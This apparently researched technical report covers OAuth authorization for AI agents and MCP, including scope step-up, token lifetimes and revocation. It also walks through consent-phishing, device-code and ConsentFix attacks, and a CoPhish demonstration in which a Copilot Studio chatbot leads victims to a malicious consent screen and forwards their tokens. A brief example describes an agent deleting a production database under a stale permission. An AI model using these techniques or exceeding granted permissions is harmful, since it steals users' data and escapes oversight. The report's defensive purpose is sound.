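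OAuth doesn't force this outcome, because a client can request a token with fewer scopes when it refreshes. Under the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, servers should accept tokens with reduced scopes, and authorization servers may grant only part of a request. Denniss also expected that users might reduce an existing grant when approving an addition to it. But somebody still has to decide to ask for a smaller token. Permissions that expire when a task ends would remove the need for that decision.

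The union can also make a client request a scope that the user has already refused. The step-up formula uses the scopes the client previously *requested*, although another passage in the specification refers to those previously *granted*. If someone unticks calendar access on the first screen and the agent later needs to edit a file, a client that follows the formula literally will request calendar access again along with edit access. Google's rule against repeating a request until the user wants the feature would prohibit this. MCP's guidance advises clients to remember recent failures so that they don't keep requesting denied scopes, but developers have to apply that advice to the formula themselves.

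### The endless loop

The software company WunderGraph discovered the reason for the union rule when it built a server with a separate scope for each kind of operation. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes a test with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript development kit. The client connected with permission to read employee records and read them successfully. When it tried to update a record, the server identified the missing write scope, and the browser opened for the user to approve it but then kept reopening.

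The client had replaced its list of scopes when it should have added to it. Its new token allowed writing but no longer reading, so the next read failed. The server specified the read scope, and the client requested only that scope and lost the write scope.

Soormally traced the error to an ambiguity in the specification. At the time, servers were supposed to include a client's existing scopes in each challenge, which would have made replacement safe. But the underlying OAuth standard defines the scope in a refusal as the scope necessary for the requested resource. WunderGraph's server followed that definition and MCP's own security advice to keep challenges precise. Including the old scopes would also have required the server to check which scopes each client already had. As a stopgap, WunderGraph added an option that makes its server include them for clients that can't keep their own list.

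Soormally asked for three clarifications, and the July 2026 revision adopts them all. A challenge describes only the current operation, so servers no longer have to include earlier scopes. Clients combine earlier scopes with the new ones. The challenge is authoritative "for the current operation", not as the complete list of scopes to request. Model Context Protocol's current draft keeps these rules. If the client applies the retry limit, any similar bug should also end in a failed operation instead of an endless series of consent screens.

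### Permission without presence

Step-up shows that the user approved a kind of action at some point, but not that they are at the keyboard when the agent acts. If the user in the file example approves `files:delete` at nine in the morning so that the agent can remove one duplicate, the agent can use the same permission to delete an entire folder at noon. The server wouldn't issue a challenge, because the token is valid and the scope is sufficient.

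WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that deletes a production database using a permission granted three hours earlier. WorkOS sells sign-in software, including a product for confirming such actions, so it has an interest in the problem, but its description matches the specification. Another OAuth standard, RFC 9470, covers *step-up authentication*, which lets a server require a recent sign-in or a stronger sign-in method. MCP's authorization rules don't include it. The similar names could mislead a buyer who hears that a product "supports step-up".

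A client refused because its token lacks a scope needs more permission, but one refused because the user signed in too long ago needs the user to sign in again. In the second case, a wider scope would make matters worse by giving more power to an agent that nobody may be watching. Refresh tokens add to this problem because they keep a connection alive for days after the user signed in.

A developer can still build a check outside the authorization flow. MCP has a feature that lets a server pause an operation and send the user to a web page. WorkOS recommends using it to have the user sign in again and give a short-lived, single-use approval tied to that user and the exact operation. The approval covers this one folder, while the scope covers any file the agent can reach.

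### Do people approve automatically?

More checks of this kind mean more prompts, and people may stop reading them. Wijesekera and colleagues warned in 2015 that users who face frequent security decisions in harmless situations may become habituated and approve all later requests. This concern motivated their study and was not one of its findings, but it is a serious objection for agents. Participants in a study by Cao and colleagues made an average of about 21 permission decisions in a month. A coding agent that asks before each command could ask its user for that many in an afternoon.

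Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts, compared with the 84% on Android. Users may be clicking through without thinking, or they may approve most prompts because they asked for the task and most of the steps the agent proposes are reasonable.

An approval rate doesn't show whether users refuse the right requests. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts and should refuse 50 of them. A careful user who refuses those 50 and another 20 approves 93%. A user who refuses 70 at random also approves 93%, but lets through about 46 of the 50 bad requests. The approval rate is informative only if we also know how many requests users should have refused and how many of those they did refuse.

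The Claude Code approval rate also doesn't carry over directly to OAuth. Claude Code's prompts mostly concern single actions, such as running a command or changing a file, while a step-up screen grants a lasting permission. Lasting permissions lead to fewer prompts, which may help people pay attention, but each mistaken approval has larger consequences. In the Android results, people accepted most requests but refused unexpected ones far more often, which is some evidence that a high approval rate can coexist with real judgment. However, those people saw less than one prompt a day.

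The sensible response to habituation is to reserve prompts for requests where a refusal would matter. The Model Context Protocol's guidance similarly recommends starting with low-risk scopes for discovery and reading, then challenging the client when it first attempts a privileged operation. It also recommends that servers log each request for more access, including the scopes requested and those granted. These logs would show which permissions people refuse, but not whether they refuse the right ones. To test that, researchers would have to mix requests that clearly exceed the user's task into ordinary work and count how many people refuse them.

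## How long does a grant last, and what ends it?

An agent keeps a permission until it expires or is revoked, which may not happen for months. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft for the IETF, notes that the 2012 standard has no binding rule on when a refresh token expires. Each provider sets its own limit, ranging from a day to no limit.

### Renewal without the user

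The calendar assistant from the first section can renew its access token without a prompt, even when the user isn't present, as Jacobsen explains in *Use OAuth 2.0 tokens on your website, app, and servers* (2022). If it renews every hour from January 10 to June 10, a single click by the user gives it 3,624 access tokens that each last at most an hour.

Watson distinguishes two limits that a provider can place on this cycle. An *authorization expiry* ends the user's permission on a set date, regardless of how active the client is. A *refresh token timeout* ends a token that the client has held for too long without exchanging it. A client that keeps exchanging its token never reaches the timeout, so only the authorization expiry sets an end date for an active connection.

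### From January to June

Suppose the user approves the assistant on January 10, last opens it on February 10 and then forgets about it. On June 10, a thief copies the refresh token from the developer's database, together with the client's credentials. How much access the thief gets depends on the provider's expiry rule and on whether the assistant kept syncing the calendar after February 10.

| Expiry rule | Assistant stopped refreshing on February 10 | Assistant kept refreshing every night |
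|---|---|---|
| None | Thief has access | Thief has access |
| 30 days unused | Access ended March 12 | Thief has access |
| 90 days unused | Access ended May 11 | Thief has access |
| Six months unused | Thief has access | Thief has access |
| 90 days after consent | Access ended April 10 | Access ended April 10 |
| One year after consent | Thief has access until next January 10 | Thief has access until next January 10 |

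Rules that end a grant after a period of disuse protect someone who has stopped using an app only if the app also stops using the grant, and an assistant that syncs in the background doesn't. Someone who steals a valid token can also keep it from expiring through disuse by refreshing it.

Legitimate companies also work around these rules. When a Salesforce change threatened to cut off idle connections, the workflow company Nintex advised customers to avoid disruption by scheduling a job that uses the connection, for example every 25 days (*Action required Salesforce security change may require reauthorisation of idle workflow connections*). This is a reasonable way to keep a quarterly report running, but it also means that a 30-day limit never takes effect.

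### What five providers do

Google's access tokens usually last an hour, according to its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. The UK Ministry of Justice's developer guide, *Token Lifetime Policy*, gives the same default for Microsoft's. Refresh tokens vary more. Microsoft's last 90 days for most applications, according to its *Refresh tokens*, and Microsoft issues a new one at every use, so an application in regular use can continue indefinitely. Refresh tokens for applications that run entirely in the browser last 24 hours, after which the application must send the user through sign-in again, though the user typically sees only a page reload.

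According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, access tokens for its newer GitHub Apps last eight hours by default, while tokens for its older OAuth apps last until someone revokes them or they go unused for a year. Under Slack's *Using token rotation*, an access token never expires unless the developer turns on rotation. Tokens then last 12 hours, and the developer can't turn rotation off again.

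Salesforce leaves much of the decision to each customer's administrator. In its *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App*, written for an earlier release, refresh tokens are valid by default until someone revokes them. In *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps*, Salesforce gave partners whose applications run at more than two customers until May 11, 2026 to adopt a 30-day limit on unused refresh tokens.

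In the table below, Google's six-month limit and the lifetime of GitHub App refresh tokens come from WorkOS's *Refresh token behavior across fourteen providers* (2026). WorkOS sells a service that manages such tokens, but it checked its figures against the providers' documentation in August 2026. The Salesforce entry on passwords comes from *Salesforce OAuth refresh token invalid grant*, a guide by Nango, another integration vendor.

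| Provider | Access token | Refresh token | Limit when unused | User changes password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Usually 1 hour | No fixed end | 6 months | Ends most access to mail; other access continues |
| Microsoft | 1 hour by default | 90 days, renewed at each use | 90 days | Ends some tokens, depending on the client |
| GitHub OAuth app | No fixed end | Usually none | 1 year | No effect documented |
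| GitHub App | 8 hours by default | 6 months, renewed at each use | 6 months | No effect documented |
| Slack, no rotation | No end | None | None documented | No effect documented |
| Slack, with rotation | 12 hours | Single use | None documented | No effect documented |
| Salesforce | Set by session timeout | Until revoked, by default | 30 days for many partner applications | Ends all tokens, according to Nango |

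The non-expiring access tokens at GitHub and Slack are the riskiest entries, because a thief who copies one can keep using it beyond an hour without a refresh token or the client's credentials.

Some refresh tokens stop working as a side effect of other rules. Google allows each client 100 refresh tokens per account, and when the client obtains another, Google invalidates the oldest without warning. It also ends refresh tokens after seven days for most applications still in testing with outside users.

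Providers have been shortening token lifetimes, mostly for new connections. Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, now defaults to 30 minutes for access tokens and 30 days for refresh tokens. Shopify's *Expiring offline access tokens required for public apps April 1 2026* requires new public apps to use expiring tokens but exempts apps created earlier. WorkOS found that GitHub tokens issued while expiry was off remain valid until the developer deletes them, even after expiry is turned on.

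### Does a new password end access?

In *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), the FBI told victims of consent phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into approving a malicious application, that they can end the access only by removing the application, "not by changing the password". This is correct for OAuth by default. A refresh token doesn't contain the password, and RFC 9700, the IETF's current security guidance for OAuth, permits providers to revoke tokens after a password change but doesn't require it. At Auth0, which runs sign-in for other businesses, a password reset ends the user's sessions but leaves refresh tokens valid, as Auth0's *Revoke Refresh Tokens When a User Successfully Resets Password* explains.

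Google is the main exception. In late 2015 it announced that a password change would revoke a user's OAuth tokens, then dropped the plan for its workplace customers. Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016) introduced a version limited at first to mail scopes, to reduce confusion for administrators and disruption for users. Google's help page still describes the policy in terms of mail. Access and refresh tokens with mail scopes stop working when the password changes.

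Even for mail, a password change doesn't always end access. Google exempts scripts built on its Apps Script platform, including those that read mail. A mail session already open over IMAP, an older protocol for reading mail, can continue until its access token expires. If the user changes the password on an Android phone, that phone's sync token survives. *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, a support page from Nylas, a company that connects applications to calendars, confirms that a calendar-only grant outlasts a password change.

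At Microsoft, whether a password change ends an app's access depends on who makes the change and where. If the user does it, Microsoft revokes password-based tokens held by public clients, such as phone apps, but not the tokens of clients with their own credentials. An AI assistant that runs on its developer's servers normally has its own credentials, so it keeps its access. An administrator can end that access by resetting the password in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center, but not by resetting it in the Azure portal.

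WorkOS lists a password change as one cause of token loss at Atlassian, the maker of Jira, and Nango reports the same for Salesforce, so the FBI's statement does not hold for every provider. It is still good advice, because few victims will know which rule covers the application they approved, and removing the application works in all these cases. Administrators and providers can also revoke access, so the FBI is wrong that only the victim can end it.

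### Detecting a stolen refresh token

RFC 9700 requires one of two safeguards for public clients' refresh tokens. The authorization server can bind the token to one copy of the client with a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Or it can *rotate* the token, issuing a new one at every refresh and retiring the old one. Clients with their own credentials already have to present them when they refresh, so RFC 9700 doesn't require either safeguard for them.

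Rotation doesn't prevent the first misuse, but it can expose the theft. Suppose the assistant refreshes every midnight, and the thief copies its current token at noon:

1. The thief exchanges the token. The authorization server issues a replacement to the thief and retires the original.
2. At midnight the assistant presents the original, which is the only token it has.
3. The server finds that someone has already used this token, so two parties must have held it. It can't tell which of them is the thief.
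4. The server revokes the replacement. The thief can't refresh again, and the assistant has to ask the user for a new approval.

If the assistant refreshes first, the thief's attempt sets off the same response. But the theft is detected only if both the thief and the assistant use the token. If the user and the assistant both stopped in February, nobody presents the retired token and the thief can go on refreshing alone. Expiring unused tokens prevents this if the token expires before it is stolen, and the IETF recommends such a limit alongside these safeguards.

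Issuing a new refresh token at each use protects against a copied token only if the old one stops working. Microsoft replaces refresh tokens at every use but doesn't revoke the old ones, and tells developers to delete them securely. A copied token can therefore remain usable, and reuse of an old token doesn't prove theft. According to WorkOS, Google doesn't rotate refresh tokens.

Rotation also makes legitimate clients more fragile. If a client crashes after the server retires the old token but before the client saves the new one, it loses the connection. If two of a client's processes refresh at the same moment, this can look like theft. Some providers therefore tolerate reuse of the old token for a short time. WorkOS reports that Atlassian allows ten minutes, during which Atlassian's breach detection doesn't respond.

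In 2025, thieves used tokens from the Drift chat application to steal data from Salesforce customers. Salesforce now requires the partners covered by its May 2026 rules to rotate refresh tokens. These partners must also list the internet addresses, at most 256, from which their servers may refresh. A thief at any other address can't use a stolen refresh token, even with the client's credentials.

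### Tokens, grants and applications

A person who wants to end access can do so at three levels, and the narrowest may achieve very little.

Revoking a token invalidates one credential. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defined a standard request that a client sends when, for example, the user logs out or uninstalls it. The provider decides whether to revoke related tokens and the grant as well. If the client revokes a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if it supports revoking access tokens. If the client revokes only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token in place, and the client can use it to get another access token moments later. Because the client has to send the request, the mechanism offers no protection against a malicious client.

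Removing a grant deletes the permission behind the tokens. When a user withdraws an application's authorization in their GitHub account settings, GitHub also revokes every token associated with it. At Slack, revoking a single token usually removes the whole authorization if the application doesn't use token rotation. If it does, only that token ends, and the application stays installed and can still receive events and new tokens. Uninstalling the application ends all its tokens in both cases.

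Disabling an application blocks it for many users at once. For example, a Salesforce administrator can restrict a connected application to approved users, and everyone else loses access unless they have a special permission to use any client. Salesforce can also suspend a partner's application from using its services altogether.

An access token may keep working for a while after someone removes the grant. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe two designs. In one, the token is a reference that the resource server checks with the authorization server at each request, so revocation takes effect almost immediately. In the other, the token itself carries the permissions and expiry time, and the resource server checks it locally. This is faster, but the resource server isn't notified of the revocation unless the two servers have a separate channel for it. Without that channel, if a user removes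 the assistant at 10:05 and its token expires at 11:00, the assistant can read the calendar for another 55 minutes.

The Ministry of Justice refuses to lengthen Microsoft's default token lifetime of one hour because, it says, it couldn't revoke a compromised session with an eight-hour token until the token expired. Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely* recommends 15 minutes for access tokens and at most 90 days for refresh tokens, although neither expires by default in the command-line application that the guide covers.

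Cutting off a compromised user everywhere takes longer when each service needs its own request. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), still a proposal, would let a security tool or a company's sign-in system tell an authorization server, in a single request, to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new sign-in.

### What MCP requires

Under the July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol, clients must keep refresh tokens confidential in storage and in transit. The authorization server decides whether to issue a refresh token, so clients must not assume they will receive one. A client that wants one should declare this when it registers, and may request the `offline_access` scope if the authorization server offers it.

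MCP servers should leave `offline_access` out of their challenges and out of `scopes_supported`, because no tool or file needs a refresh token to work. As described in the previous section, a client with no other guidance requests every scope in `scopes_supported`, so including `offline_access` there would lead it to ask for lasting access even for a single lookup.

The protocol's refresh-token rules set no maximum lifetime. Two agents running the same MCP software can therefore keep access for very different periods, depending on which authorization server issued their tokens.

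### Time limits in financial law

European Union law limits how long a budgeting application can read a customer's bank account before the customer must repeat strong authentication, such as entering a password and a code from their phone. Delegated Regulation 2018/389 originally let banks wait up to 90 days before repeating the check. An amendment extended this to 180 days and, since July 2023, has barred banks from asking sooner unless they have evidence of fraud or unauthorized access. EU legislators provisionally agreed on new payments legislation in November 2025, but the 180-day rule stays in force until its replacement applies.

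The United States chose a longer period and a different test. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's October 2024 rule on personal financial data would require a company to obtain a new authorization at least once a year to keep collecting a customer's data. Banks challenged the rule, and the bureau began to reconsider it. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until the reconsideration was finished.

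The European check establishes that the customer is present, while the American one would establish whether they still want the service. Both time limits run from something the customer did, so background syncing can't extend them. Neither would have prevented the theft in the January example, because even the shorter limit, 180 days from January 10, runs to July 9, after the theft. But the thief would have had 29 days under the European limit and seven months under the American one. Under a rule based on disuse, they might have had unlimited time.

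### Agents that work while the user is away

Short grants work badly for an agent meant to act while its user is away. Watson expects interruptions to affect users of background applications most, such as travel managers that watch an inbox. An agent that loses access on the second day of a holiday can't rebook a canceled flight, and its user may be on a plane and unable to restore access.

Limits that are too short can also push developers toward riskier arrangements. Google lets administrators of its cloud platform require users to sign in again after a set period of one to 24 hours. When that period ends, any agent that relies on the user's access to the platform stops. Google therefore tells developers not to run long server jobs on a user's credentials. The usual alternative is a service account, which belongs to the application and needs no user's consent. The job then keeps running,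 but with the application-level access described in the first section, which doesn't end when the employee who set it up changes their mind or leaves.

An end date that the user chooses for the task fits better. Watson gives the example of a ten-day authorization at a provider that also requires a refresh at least every seven days. If a traveler granted this to an agent, a refresh on day two would return a token good for seven more days, and eight days would remain on the authorization. A refresh on day seven would return a token good for only three days, because no token may outlast the authorization. If the agent waited until day eight to refresh, its token would already have expired. The client would receive both deadlines in advance and could warn the traveler before the trip. Watson also suggests a page at the provider where users can extend a grant themselves.

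Different permissions can have different end dates. Watson gives the example of indefinite access to basic identity details alongside short-lived access to a calendar. Developers then have more tokens to manage and users have more approvals to give, but this allows a compromise for agents, with a long grant for reading and a short one for sending or paying. If the short grant runs out while the user is away, the agent can still watch the inbox and prepare a reply for the user to approve.

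## How does consent phishing work, and what has reduced it?

In consent phishing, the victim approves a malicious application on a genuine consent screen, which gives the attacker a lasting grant of access. Microsoft also calls this an illicit consent grant. Providers and employers have responded mainly by checking who publishes applications and by preventing ordinary users from granting some approvals. These measures protect personal accounts less, and some newer attacks avoid the consent screen.

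### The attack step by step

The FBI's alert of September 1, 2026 outlines how the attack works:

1. The attacker registers an application with a provider such as Microsoft or Google, under a name that suggests file storage or identity verification.
2. The attacker sets it up to request extensive permissions, such as reading and writing email and files.
3. The target receives a message with a plausible reason to follow a link, such as a draft article to review.
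4. The link leads to the provider's real sign-in page. The target signs in there, so the attacker never sees the password.
5. The provider asks whether to allow the application. If the target agrees, the attacker can read mail, send messages in the target's name and copy files for as long as the grant lasts.

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, doesn't stop consent phishing. It confirms that the account's owner is signing in, and in this attack the owner does sign in and consent. The provider then issues tokens that the application can use without repeating the check.

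Checking the web address doesn't help much either. In a campaign that Microsoft analyzed in 2021, a link to review and sign a document led to Microsoft's own sign-in address. The remaining clues are the message, the application's name and the permissions it requests, which people often overlook.

The FBI says attackers have been targeting prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances since late 2025. The attackers have posed as government officials, journalists and other public figures on a messaging application, and presented the malicious link as a shared file. In earlier campaigns they posed as event planners who needed to verify a guest's identity. The FBI didn't give the number of victims or describe the attackers' aims or origins (Kapko, 2026, *FBI raises alarm over deceptive phishing campaign targeting prominent people*).

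### The Google Docs worm

A worm that spread through Gmail in May 2017 had already made the attack well known by then. Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017) explains that users received what looked like a contact's invitation to open a Google Doc. The link led to an attacker's application, which asked for access to the user's account, supposedly to open the document. If the user agreed, the application sent the same message to their contacts.

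Google ended the campaign within an hour and estimated that it had affected fewer than 0.1% of users. Threatpost reported this as up to 1 million people, based on Gmail's one billion active users at the time. Google found that the attacker had accessed contact information but no other data.

Google revoked all the attacker's access and removed the application. Its workplace customers didn't need to do anything further. Google also promised stricter policies for OAuth applications and closer monitoring of suspicious ones. A provider can act this quickly because it controls the authorization server that holds every grant.

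The worm was also unusually easy to notice. The email security company Cloudmark (2017) began flagging the messages as spam within a minute of their first appearance. It said the attack might have lasted much longer if the attackers had chosen specific targets. The campaign in the FBI's alert is consistent with that, since attackers were still running it most of a year after it began.

### What a verified publisher proves

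In 2021 Microsoft reported a recent increase in consent phishing. Attackers gave their applications names such as "Enable4Calc" and "SettingsEnabler" to make them look like ordinary office tools. Such names are easy to invent, so one defense is to check who is behind the application. Under publisher verification, Microsoft confirms a developer's identity through its partner program and marks the developer's applications as verified. According to Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025), Microsoft introduced a setting in 2020 that stops users from approving unverified applications from outside their organization.

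Attackers then obtained verified status. On December 15, 2022, Microsoft learned that someone had impersonated real companies when joining its partner program and had added that status to malicious applications. Microsoft's *Threat actor consent phishing campaign abusing the verified publisher process* (2023) reports that the attackers used these applications to steal email, mainly from customers in the UK and Ireland. Microsoft disabled the applications for all customers, notified the affected organizations and made its vetting stricter.

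Verification still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to deceive Microsoft before the user. But a false verification is worse than none, since it gets the application past any policy that trusts verified publishers. Even a correct verification only identifies the publisher and doesn't show what the application will do.

### Limits on what users may approve

An organization can also limit which permissions users may approve, whoever published the app. In a guide to investigating these attacks, Microsoft's incident-response team reports that attackers use a combination of six groups of permissions in 99% of cases: mail, contacts, mailbox settings, people, files and notes. The attacks usually target ordinary employees, who could traditionally approve access to their own mailboxes without asking anyone.

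Microsoft has since changed its default policy in three stages. Each stage added permissions that only an administrator can approve for most third-party applications.

| Rollout | What now needs an administrator's approval |
|---|---|
| Mid-July to August 2025 | Reading or changing all the files and SharePoint sites a user can access |
| Late October to late November 2025 | Reading or changing mail, mailbox settings, calendars, Teams chats and online meetings |
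| Early June to early July 2026 | Changing contacts, reading shared contacts, and access to tasks and the user's list of relevant people |

The July 2025 change was on by default, except for customers who had already blocked user consent, adopted Microsoft's earlier recommended settings or written their own policy (Microsoft, 2025). The October change, described in Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025), also applied only to organizations that let Microsoft manage the policy. It covered older ways of reading mail, such as IMAP, as well as Microsoft's current interface. Microsoft's *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs* (2026) describes the third stage.

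Microsoft also keeps a short allowlist so that people don't lose access to their mail. Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* names six mail applications that users may still approve themselves, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird. The list identifies each application by its registered ID, so a malicious one can't qualify by copying a name. An allowlist protects strongly against unknown applications, but someone has to keep it up to date, and it doesn't help if a listed application is compromised.

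### What the new defaults left open

None of the three changes removed existing grants. If an employee approved a malicious application in September 2025, it could still read their mail in December. An application needed an administrator's approval only for new users or additional permissions.

The policy also doesn't restrict some permissions that attackers use. Datadog Security Labs expected the October change to restrict every permission among its examples except access to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking application. But `Mail.Send`, which lets an application send email as the user, isn't in Microsoft's published list or in Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions*, which lists all 36 restricted permissions as of May 2026. Both lists also omit `Files.Read`, which covers the user's own files, although Microsoft announced the July change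 as a restriction on access to "files and sites". Microsoft's investigation guide mentions `Files.Read` as a permission that most people don't regard as high-risk.

Datadog Security Labs points out that the policy also doesn't apply to people with roles such as Application Administrator, who can approve any delegated permission for any application. An attacker who deceives one of them can obtain permissions that an ordinary employee couldn't grant.

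Applications created inside the organization are another gap, because any employee can register one by default. An attacker who has taken over one account can use it to register a malicious application and ask colleagues to approve it. The October change greatly reduced what such an application can obtain, and organizations can narrow the gap further by not letting ordinary employees register applications.

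All of these policies depend on an organization having an administrator. The FBI describes attackers who contact people through personal accounts. If the target's mail account is also personal, nobody else has to approve the request, so the target's own judgment matters much more. The FBI's advice to verify the sender independently is most useful in these cases.

### Do administrators make better decisions?

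Some guidance is stricter than Microsoft's default. Maester, a tool for checking Microsoft security settings, cites a US government baseline under which only administrators may approve third-party applications. *The Current Landscape of OAuth Attacks* (Kaleli, Marty and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same rule.

One objection is that this passes the same difficult decision to someone with less time to make it. The decision can be hard even for specialists. The security company Red Canary describes an investigation into a user who had let the ChatGPT application read their mail. The application was OpenAI's own, but confirming that took much the same steps as investigating a real attack. Administrators may also have little information on which to base the decision, as Longo and colleagues found when they compared ways of installing Microsoft 365 add-ins.

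Administrator approval also slows down useful tools. Under Microsoft's default, even a harmless scheduling assistant that reads calendars now has to wait for approval. Employees can't request approval unless their organization has set up a process for it. Microsoft acknowledges that the most secure settings may create more work for administrators.

But administrators have some advantages over employees. The attacker wrote the message to deceive the employee, and administrators can review the request without the same pressure to open a document or join an event. They can also check whether the application's web address looks suspicious and whether the organization that registered it is new.

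An attacker also gets fewer chances. Suppose a malicious application reaches 500 employees, and each has an independent 1% chance of approving it. The probability that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{500} \approx 0.993$$

If one administrator decides instead, and wrongly approves one malicious application in five, the probability falls to about 20%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that central approval can help even if the administrator is far more error-prone than the average employee. But a single mistake can affect the whole organization, particularly if the administrator grants application-level access. Administrators can limit the damage by making an application available only to the people who need it.

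Administrators can manage the workload more easily if they review only risky requests. Microsoft recommends letting users approve selected low-risk permissions for applications from verified publishers. Its risk-based step-up consent feature sends suspicious requests to an administrator, such as those from newly registered applications without a verified publisher. This feature is unrelated to MCP's step-up authorization. A Microsoft report also shows which applications have the most failed consent requests, so administrators can review popular tools first. They can also approve well-known applications in advance.

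### Finding and removing malicious applications

Policy changes don't revoke existing grants, so organizations also need to audit those grants. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* describes tools for finding which permissions applications have and which users authorized them. Microsoft's investigation guide suggests looking for misspelled or unusually bland names, suspicious web addresses and applications with access to everyone's data. A careful attacker can choose a convincing name, so investigators have to check the permissions too.

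An audit is better at ending long-running access than at preventing theft, because an approval can take between 30 minutes and 24 hours to appear in Microsoft's audit log. The Google Docs worm was over within an hour. If the organization hadn't turned on auditing before the attack, it has no log to investigate.

Microsoft advises investigators who find a malicious application to disable it instead of deleting it. A deleted application can return if another user approves it, whereas a disabled one can't obtain new tokens or approvals. They should also report it to Microsoft, which can disable it for every customer at once, as it did after the 2022 campaign. This protects people who haven't discovered the attack, but it can't recover email the attacker has already copied.

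### Is there evidence that the defenses work?

Neither Microsoft nor the security companies that track consent phishing appear to have published figures comparing it before and after the new defaults. In 2025, before the defaults had taken full effect, the security company Proofpoint predicted that requiring administrator approval would "hamstring" attackers who impersonate applications.

Most of the available numbers on consent phishing come from before these measures. SC Media, citing Proofpoint's data, reported that more than two dozen users in 20 organizations approved attackers' applications in one campaign in early 2025. Account takeovers followed in five cases. These counts include only the cases Proofpoint could see, and they can't show a decline without a matching figure for 2026.

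Microsoft's 99% figure suggests that its policy mostly targets the right permissions, but it doesn't show how many attacks the policy prevented, because attackers can switch to requesting permissions that users are still allowed to approve. Microsoft could estimate that better by comparing organizations that moved to the new default with those that kept a more permissive policy, while accounting for other differences in their security.

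Total phishing volume wouldn't be a good measure either. Kaleli and colleagues report that attackers abuse OAuth less often than they use traditional phishing, but that the consequences can be severe. A modest fall in consent phishing could therefore matter a great deal without showing up in the total. Such a fall could also mean that attackers had switched to methods that consent policies don't cover.

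### Attacks that avoid the consent screen

Two other methods also trick people during a genuine sign-in and give the attacker tokens. Reports sometimes group them with consent phishing, but they require different defenses.

| Attack | What the victim does | Do limits on user consent stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent phishing | Approves a malicious application | Yes, if they cover the permissions requested |
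| Device-code phishing | Enters a code that completes the attacker's sign-in | Not reliably, because the victim is completing a sign-in and may not be approving a new application |
| ConsentFix | Gives the attacker an authorization code | No, because the code belongs to an application that Microsoft already trusts |

Device-code sign-in is for equipment that is awkward to type on, such as printers and conference-room screens. The device displays a short code, and the user enters it on a computer or phone to sign the device in. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts this process, persuades the victim to enter the code, and receives the tokens.

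In early 2026 Microsoft described the technique as emerging and still smaller in scale than the main phishing trends. Security Point Break's *Phishing kits abuse Microsoft login codes to steal cloud access* (2026) reports that the security company LevelBlue then saw a surge that peaked in May, which it attributes to ready-made phishing kits. The surge followed Microsoft's 2025 policy changes, but the timing alone doesn't show that those changes drove attackers to the new method. An organization that doesn't use such devices has little reason to allow this form of sign-in.

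NVISO's *ConsentFix (a.k.a. AuthCodeFix)* describes an attack that targets the OAuth authorization code. The victim signs in to one of Microsoft's own applications, and the attacker then persuades them to hand over the resulting code. The victim sees no consent screen, even if they have never used the application before, because Microsoft has already approved these applications for every user. PKCE doesn't prevent the attack, because it protects a code only from someone who didn't start the exchange, and here the attacker started it.

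NVISO recommends restricting the affected applications to employees who need them, which protects everyone else. It also suggests allowing sign-ins only from trusted locations and managed devices. This second measure may be less effective because, as NVISO notes, exchanging a stolen code doesn't trigger a new check of the device or location. Tokens that work only on the device where the user signed in would address the theft more directly, but Microsoft so far supports them for only a limited number of applications.

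## How has consent phishing reached AI agents?

Attackers can use AI agents for consent phishing in two ways. They can use an agent as bait, in the form of a chatbot that leads the victim to an ordinary consent screen, or they can try to get the victim to approve the agent itself on the consent screen. Security researchers have demonstrated both on Microsoft's platform but haven't reported any real victims.

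### A chatbot as bait

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets people build chatbots, which the company calls agents, with little programming. In October 2025 Datadog Security Labs showed that an attacker could build an agent whose login button leads to a malicious application's consent screen, and named the technique CoPhish. Whoever builds the agent can edit its preset sign-in workflow, so the attack doesn't need a language model to persuade anyone.

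The page arouses little suspicion mainly because of its address. Copilot Studio can publish an agent on a demonstration page at copilotstudio.microsoft.com, which resembles the addresses of Microsoft's own Copilot assistants. The greeting is also similar, and a visitor who overlooks a "Microsoft Power Platform" icon may mistake the page for one of those assistants. After approving the application, the victim receives a numeric code from a real Microsoft service and types it into the chat, which is a normal step for these agents. The chatbot then works as expected, but it also sends the victim's token to the attacker. The token is sent from Microsoft's servers, so the victim's web traffic shows no connection to the attacker.

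An attacker can build the agent in their own organization, but Microsoft's consent policies still determine what the victim can approve. According to SC Media, Microsoft said upcoming policy changes would reduce the risk for unprivileged users. The October 2025 change described in the previous section reduced that risk but left application administrators exposed.

Microsoft also said that the technique relies on social engineering and that it was evaluating more safeguards, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*. The technique does rely on social engineering, but part of the deception comes from the use of Microsoft's own web address. A stricter consent policy can't fully fix this, because the login button can lead to any address, including a fake sign-in page.

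SC Media called CoPhish a campaign, but Datadog Security Labs described only a demonstration. Datadog advises companies to watch for unexpected new agents, edits to an agent's sign-in workflow and unusual consents. The first two signs appear only if the attacker builds the agent inside the company, so consent records are a more dependable way to detect an attack.

### Blueprints and the agents made from them

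Organizations use Microsoft Entra to manage accounts and sign-in. Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents, so an agent can have its own account and permissions. Many companies will have such accounts without planning for them, because every new Copilot Studio agent gets one and customers can't opt out, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*.

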